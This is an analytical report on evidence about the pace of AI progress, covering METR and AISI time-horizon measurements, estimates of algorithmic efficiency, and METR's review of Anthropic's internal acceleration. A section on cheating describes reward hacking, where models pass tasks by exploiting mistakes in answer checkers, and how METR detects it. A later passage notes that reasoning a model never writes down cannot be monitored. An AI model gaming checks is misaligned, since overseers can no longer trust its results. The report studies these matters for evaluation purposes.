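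METR had too few long tasks to measure progress far along either line. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five of those, and no task takes longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds on nearly every long task, the data no longer determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

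The few long tasks may also be shorter than their labels. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high. Correcting for this might cut the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR considers anything from 0% to 60% possible. The correction had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so the error would make recent growth look faster than it was.

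Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human timings more generally, for relying on a very small and biased group of people close to METR. Errors in the timings would affect the doubling time only if their size varied with task length, for instance because unfamiliarity with a project adds more time to long tasks.

### Cyberattack tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has applied the method to hacking. In its tasks, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. In late 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every eight months, and the UK government publicised that figure with the institute's first report on AI trends. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.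 Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

AISI counts the fall in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration. The later estimate covers only the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, so some of the difference could come from the choice of period. Leaving out any one model from that period gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determines the result. AISI also fitted METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onwards and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included.

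It is harder to say how much progress sped up with the two newest models, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 completed five. AISI could calculate a horizon for them only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates were too high for any estimate. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

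AISI also has two longer exercises, in which a model starts inside a small simulated company network with no active defenders and attacks it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These results confirm that the spring models could carry out long attacks, but AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

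### Cheating and training for the test

A model sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the program that checks its answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. If newer models do it more often or hide it better, part of the growth in time horizons comes from cheating. METR searches the records of each run for signs of reward hacking, has people review suspicious runs, and changes the scores where necessary. These changes may make a horizon too short, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

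Developers could also have trained on the tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and dropping them raises or lowers most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6 is the exception, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorised the ones it did unusually well on.

The concern that these tests favour what RL teaches is harder to dismiss. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. METR has found exponential growth in task lengths in other fields too, though the lengths differ greatly between fields. But the agents it tested did much worse when people judged the whole of their work than when a program checked the result.

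In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. A benchmark-based estimate is more than 30 times as long. He argues that the gap is also widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. That would mean task lengths take longer to double on real work than on benchmarks.

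Naam also cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 14 points a year, about every four months. The faster rise in the ECI and the shorter doubling time are therefore much the same finding in different units.

The bias towards checkable tasks matters less when estimating the risk from hacking than when estimating some other risks. A program can check whether an attack worked, so RL can train hacking directly. Even if acceleration on AISI's tasks were confined to checkable work, it would still concern anyone who defends a network. It would be weaker evidence about dangers that depend on long-term planning or persuasion.

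### Readings from autumn 2026

METR replaced its saturated tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for public models on a new set. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

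For September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, the extrapolation above gives a horizon of 24 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 40 hours if it doubles every four. A horizon of a working week matches the faster rate. This is good evidence that the higher pace has lasted beyond the first reasoning models. It doesn't suggest that the pace is still rising, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR estimated in January for the period since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

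The models did poorly on the tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A first result on a new kind of task can't show a rate of progress, so it is unclear whether models are improving more slowly at judgement or started from a lower level.

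Two other findings point to a possible second step in 2026. One concerns unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make this position untenable. Those models are included in the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which METR found the 1.9-fold acceleration.

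The other finding comes from tests in which a model has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure a model's time horizon under this restriction, which is how long people need for the questions that the model gets right half the time. The horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019 and was roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than five months later. At the earlier pace, growth from three to 15 minutes would have taken more than two years.

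Longer written reasoning can't explain this jump, because models can't write out their reasoning on this test. The jump also matters for safety, since people can't monitor reasoning that a model never writes down. But the estimate covers only one model, Astra, which came so close to the maximum on these tasks that its true horizon could be anywhere between eight minutes and an hour. Researchers will need harder questions and several more models to tell whether Astra was an exception or the start of a faster trend.

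## How fast algorithms improve, and whether that rate is rising

Capability scores and task lengths rise because developers use more compute and use it better. Researchers can estimate compute from the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from, but they can't observe the quality of an algorithm directly. They usually count any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technology, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the assumed effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

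### A scaling law with a time term

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 that they or others had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. In simplified form, their equation is

L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of text used to train it and t is the number of years since a base year. Fitting the equation gives the constants A, B, α and β, and also n and d, the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. If n and d were zero, a model from 2023 would do no better than one from 2012 with the same size and data.

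Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d through better methods alone. That gives the halving time and the yearly factor:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (n + d)

yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

If n and d are both 0.52, for example, the halving time is eight months. Ho and colleagues estimate 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold saving a year. Their 95% interval runs from 4.5 months (6.3-fold a year) to 14.3 months (1.8-fold a year). Compounded over nine years, the slow end gives a 190-fold saving and the fast end a 17-million-fold saving. Their central figure for 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold.

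The main difficulty is that compute and methods improved over the same years. Few models in the data combine old methods with a lot of compute, or new methods with very little, so it is hard to tell which produced a gain. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and note that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold saving in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites later work suggesting that correcting for this overlap might cut the estimated total gain from algorithms by about a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a study published in 2024.

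### Efficiency at a fixed benchmark score

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better answers, and Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pre-training. Later researchers have therefore mostly asked how much compute or money it takes to reach a given benchmark score.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the gain at about six times a year, a figure that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses. It models a capability score as

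score = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, researchers need models that share their methods but differ in compute. This estimate relies on only 12 of them, from three generations of Meta's Llama. If k were half as large, the same yearly rise in b would be worth 36 times the compute instead of six. A more direct calculation in the same paper tracks the least compute that any model needed for a given score. It has a median of about ten times a year and a range from 2 to 400.

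In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and autumn 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged per token. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

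Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaving providers little room for a markup. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, and a factor of about 3 a year remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions. This factor measures the falling cost of running a model, so it does not confirm the similar figure of 2.7 that Ho and colleagues found for the compute needed to train one.

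Unadjusted price falls are often much larger. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold drop over two years in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Prices per token can also exaggerate progress, because reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose over the period they studied, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

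### Catching up with a level already reached

The highest estimates measure a different rate, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates this rate for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, it finds the least compute any model had used to reach that level by a given date, and fits a line to these minimums. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

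These figures are very uncertain. The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the method favours outliers because it selects the model with the lowest compute estimate at each level. It also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. The author expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

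Catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows the goal is achievable, and it can train its model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train the first model at some level, and a year later a rival uses 5 × 10^24 to train an equally good one on that model's answers. The rival needed 20 times less compute, but the leader can't get the same saving on its next model this way, because there is no better model to copy. Multiplying the leader's compute by the catch-up rate will therefore overestimate effective compute at the frontier.

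*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its regression separates the effects of training compute, release period and developer. Methods that spread through the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

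The least compute that any major developer used to reach a low fixed score fell much faster, by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of about 8,000. Over the two and a half years of data, these declines average about 5-fold and 36-fold a year. The same models therefore yield an estimate near that of Ho and colleagues for the typical model, and one in MIRI's range for the model that used the least compute.

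Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. Training compute for the top models in their data rose almost 5,000-fold. That probably overstates growth at the actual frontier, because they treated Meta's Llama 2 as the best model of the first period even though GPT-4 was already available.

A fast catch-up rate mainly means that dangerous abilities spread quickly once someone has developed them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year and points out that governments would have to lower any legal threshold based on training compute as efficiency improves.

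### Savings that grow with scale

If algorithms really became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to identify the improvements responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to do this through experiments known as ablations. The researchers started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced individual components with older equivalents and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

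Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, a type of network common before the transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then included estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to only about 76.

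They found that most of the missing efficiency came from savings that grow with the size of the training run. In experiments with networks of up to 29 million parameters, extra compute reduced the error of transformers faster than that of LSTMs. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

This pattern follows from the different slopes. Let C be training compute, and count only the error above the minimum that any model could reach. If this error falls in proportion to C^(−p) for LSTMs and C^(−q) for transformers, the transformer's saving grows in proportion to

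C^(1 − p/q)

Because the exponent q is larger than p, the saving grows without limit as compute increases. On the paper's figures, it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at any scale.

The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, put more of the compute into model size. Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, increases model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small training runs but increasingly different results for larger ones.

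The researchers extrapolated all these effects to a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their benchmark for 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the savings multiply. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold saving each year and is 6.5 times smaller than the figure of 22,000.

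The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the reference algorithm. Suppose nobody invents anything after the mixture-of-experts transformer, and developers only multiply their compute by 4.1 each year, the historical rate. Algorithmic efficiency still appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. But measured progress is zero if the reference is an ordinary transformer, since the mixture-of-experts version saves a constant factor of two at any scale.

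The same effect could create a false appearance of acceleration. If developers increased compute 10-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, apparent progress relative to an LSTM would rise from 63% to about 120% a year without any new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the opposite case with an extreme model, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, so capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing.

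That paper presents the evidence that past progress favoured large scales as conclusive, which is too strong. The experiments used tiny networks, and a small error in the measured slopes grows large when extrapolated to real training budgets. An earlier version of the analysis, which Tadepalli uses, put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. Researchers have also spent far more effort on finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the basic point has wide support. Ho and colleagues had already warned that some innovations bring little benefit at small scales, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho mostly endorsed the new findings.

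### Ideas, engineering and data

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the headline rates mix several kinds of improvement, few of which can continue as an exponential trend. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction to Kaplan scaling, better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Engineering that makes fuller use of chips can also save a lot, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Other advances, such as longer inputs and reasoning, let models do new things and are hard to express as savings.

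The essay also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that better methods and more efficient use of hardware yielded about a 4-fold gain each year. Its author suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its training software may at first use only 40% of their capacity instead of the usual 60%. Engineers who restore the old level might claim a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice. The author has no experience of training language models and doesn't know how Amodei arrived at his number, so this is only a possible explanation.

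As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a recent small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The author suggests that this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total. Excluding hardware, they multiply to a 100-fold saving in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. That is far below MIRI's catch-up rate, even though nanochat was also catching up with a level already reached.

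Experiments support the importance of data. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared model designs and datasets from 2019 with those from 2025. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 datasets draw on far more of the web, and their creators train separate models to select the most useful text. Most of the improvement came from the data, although Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on the models mattered much less. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the ablation experiments, found gains of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size were held constant.

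*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name for all the gains that compute doesn't explain. A better name wouldn't change the measured rate, and developers benefit from needing less compute whatever the reason. But the distinction affects forecasts, because a company can copy a better algorithm at almost no cost, while it may have to pay experts for better data or first train a stronger model to generate it.

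### Whether the rate itself is rising

No published estimate establishes that algorithms are improving at an increasing rate, though the estimates might suggest this when listed roughly by the period they cover.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 2012–2019 | Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 1.7 |
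| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a fixed prediction error | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Training compute for a fixed score, typical model | 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3 |
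| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least training compute for a level already reached | 16–60 |

But the rows differ in definition as well as period. Amodei made a similar comparison when he wrote that progress had "probably sped up significantly" since a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year. That estimate, in the first row, was for image classifiers, while his guess of 4 was for the methods of frontier AI companies in general. Even for image classifiers, a later study with a different method estimated a halving time of 9 months instead of 16, or a yearly factor of 2.5 instead of 1.7. The two studies covered overlapping periods, so much of the difference probably comes from the method.

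Ho and colleagues ran the most direct test. They allowed the rate of improvement to change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated the fit for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said their data were too limited to rule out a weaker one. Their data also end in 2023, before reasoning models arrived.

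The shift to reasoning models may have caused a real but temporary rise in the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the shift was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it also required much more computation per answer. If that gain had come within one year, on top of the usual 2.7-fold improvement, the year's total would have been 27-fold. This would fit the step up in capability scores around 2024. It would not imply faster progress in later years unless developers kept finding improvements of that size.

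Falling prices are another possible sign of acceleration. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Models reached the high scores more recently, so the difference could reflect faster progress. It could also arise because prices fall fastest soon after models first reach a level, when few companies offer it and nobody has yet built a small model that matches it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare how fast prices fell in the first year after each level became available.

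Even a substantial acceleration would be hard to detect with the existing estimates. Tadepalli combined four of them into an average growth rate of 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale (about 2.5 times a year), with a range from 0.42 to 2.02. If the true rate had started at that average and then doubled to 1.84 (6.3 times a year), it would still be within the range. To detect the change, researchers would need to make the same measurement, with the same reference algorithm, on models from before and after 2024. Outside researchers often can't do this because companies no longer publish compute figures for many frontier models.

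## What is measured inside the laboratories

AI companies know how much compute they use, how well their unreleased models perform and how much work their researchers hand over to AI. They publish only part of this, and outsiders can rarely check it. METR received what it called unprecedented access to such data for its assessment of Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees. It also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and counts of merged code (code accepted into the company's software). METR took no payment, though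 Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive, and two Anthropic researchers collected data and ran analyses for METR.

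The main measurement uses the AECI. Three of the unreleased models in it, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so one year brought roughly as much progress as the previous two.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the AECI's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the statistical uncertainty in the fitted rates. A year of progress would equal about 16 months at the earlier rate if the true figure were 1.3, and three years if it were 3.

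The result surprised METR. Research usually yields diminishing returns, and much of the past improvement in models came from more compute, so a large acceleration would require other inputs to grow very fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. METR's surprise makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

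### How firm the doubling is

Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny lists two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would distort the comparison.

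Unusually slow growth at the start of the period would have a similar effect. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 20% higher than the measured pace, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR mentions this possibility and gives reasons why growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws the published chart in several ways, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Epoch AI found almost the same rate as that earlier one for the best public models since 2024. If a point represents about as much progress on both indices, Anthropic's earlier pace was ordinary for the industry, and a low baseline is less likely to explain the speedup. This is a rough check, because Anthropic's index uses its own selection of benchmarks and the match could be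 a coincidence.

A more serious limit is that the AECI, like the public measures, is biased towards tasks that are easy to grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, whose goals are harder to define.

Some of the possible errors would understate the acceleration. METR saw signs that certain growth rates had risen again recently, which an average over the whole year would partly hide. It also found that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models. The public evidence therefore supports an acceleration at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish that the pace doubled.

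### Compute, AI and other causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute can contribute to progress without speeding it up. If a company triples its training compute every year, compute adds the same amount to the growth rate each year, so it can't explain why the rate went up. The extra speed has to come from methods, data or how efficiently Anthropic used its chips.

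METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A pace 1.9 times the old one is a 90% increase. AI would account for 72 of those percentage points and other causes for 18, so without AI's help Anthropic's models would now be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks that other causes were more important in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI's share has grown since.

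Outsiders can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration mainly to AI. The public findings are that training compute did not cause the acceleration and that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. These findings don't rule out other explanations, such as better research management or a few unusually good ideas.

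Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes another cause, the compute that researchers use to test ideas. METR's exclusion concerns training compute, the amount that goes into the models themselves. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI makes a research team's labour four times as productive. Progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55) if compute for experiments stays the same, and four times as fast if the company also quadruples that compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand labour and compute together, since faster researchers can make use of more experiments.

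On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share falls below half. However, the argument infers Anthropic's compute purchases from its incentive to buy, not from a record of purchases. And if the company bought the compute because AI had made experiments more useful, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters in practice because, as Tadepalli points out, it would favour regulations that restrict compute for research.

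METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding does not show how much faster progress could become, and METR concludes only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration.

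### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The evidence in the public version centres on the AECI, so criticism of that index addresses only part of METR's case, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the rest is.

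Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

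His argument about the roadmap is reasonable for technical details but less persuasive for summary figures. A rival would learn little from the range of METR's other indicators alone, but that range would help outsiders judge the conclusion. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how people saw its progress, since it planned to sell shares to the public later in November, according to KSL. It is hard to say which way that interest would have influenced the redactions, because investors may welcome fast progress, but evidence that AI is accelerating its own development could invite regulation.

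Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine the evidence. METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### Did Claude Mythos cause a jump?

Scores for Anthropic's models rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. A single jump can look like a faster pace if someone compares only the start and end of the year. The invented numbers below are for two companies that each gain 15 points a year until October 2025. One then doubles its pace, while the other keeps its old pace but also jumps 15 points once, after six months.

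| Months after October 2025 | Points gained at double the pace | Points gained at the old pace with one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 (just after the jump) | 15 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 |

Both companies gain 30 points in the year, but in the last six months the first gains another 15 points and the second only 7.5. The next year, the first would gain 30 points and the second 15. Models finished after Mythos Preview are therefore the most useful for telling a jump from a lasting change, which is why the unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 are so important to METR's case.

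METR's data count against a jump alone, and less strongly against a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay finds that a large jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the chart quite well. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, this growth would add about 24 points over the next year, compared with 29 if METR's recent trend continued. This is an informal fit to a small number of models, so it can't establish which account is right, but it shows how much of the measured acceleration could be a one-off gain.

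The cause of the jump is also disputed. One of dprkay's charts shows Mythos replacing Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models. A larger model could produce a single gain even if researchers were finding better methods at the same rate as before. METR's finding on training compute makes this a less likely explanation for the whole year. Mythos could also have sped up research on its successors, as dprkay expects, but only after researchers had time to use it and finish training new models. If so, AI's help can explain the steeper slope after the jump but not the jump itself.

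Anthropic's staff reported large benefits from using Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examined a claim that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, which Anthropic had said it took seriously. Redwood Research reasoned that if this applied to all of an employee's work, Anthropic would have to value the AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. It considered an effect that large very unlikely. A model can help a programmer write code four times as fast without speeding up the rest of the job.

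### Why public scores can look linear

Epoch AI's record scores rose in a straight line from September 2024 until mid-2026, while METR found that Anthropic's scores had started rising faster. Both results can be correct because they cover different groups of models.

A company that is catching up can accelerate even if the frontier does not. Epoch AI's record, which belongs to whichever company is ahead, rose by about 12 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic's best model had been five points behind GPT-5 at the start, Anthropic would have gained about 17 points in those ten months, or 21 a year, while the record kept its old pace. METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this effect, although METR doesn't offer catching up as its explanation.

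Longer delays before release can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 30 points a year afterwards. In October 2025 the company releases a model it finished two months earlier. A year later, because of longer safety tests, it releases one it finished seven months earlier. The public sees the progress made between August 2025 and March 2026, which is 2.5 points at the old rate and 12.5 at the new one. The total of 15 points looks like an unchanged pace, although the internal models gained 30 points between the two releases. If the delay had stayed at two months, the public would have seen a gain of 27.5 points.

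The gap between Anthropic's unreleased and public models seems to have been small for most of the year. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased versions on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The unreleased models also did not produce most of the measured acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) had already put the acceleration at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's newer models raised this to 1.9.

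Zvi is therefore right that the internal models weaken the case for a single jump at Mythos, but including them changed the estimated rate only modestly. Public data from Anthropic alone may be enough to detect an acceleration. The industry-wide record is a poor substitute because it mixes several companies' progress and leaves out every model that does not take the lead.

### What Anthropic told the public

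In the months before METR published its estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up, Anthropic published two lower figures. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi reports, and the Haiku card later gave 1.7. The three figures don't establish a trend, because the first is a minimum and the others are central estimates, and METR had data from additional models.

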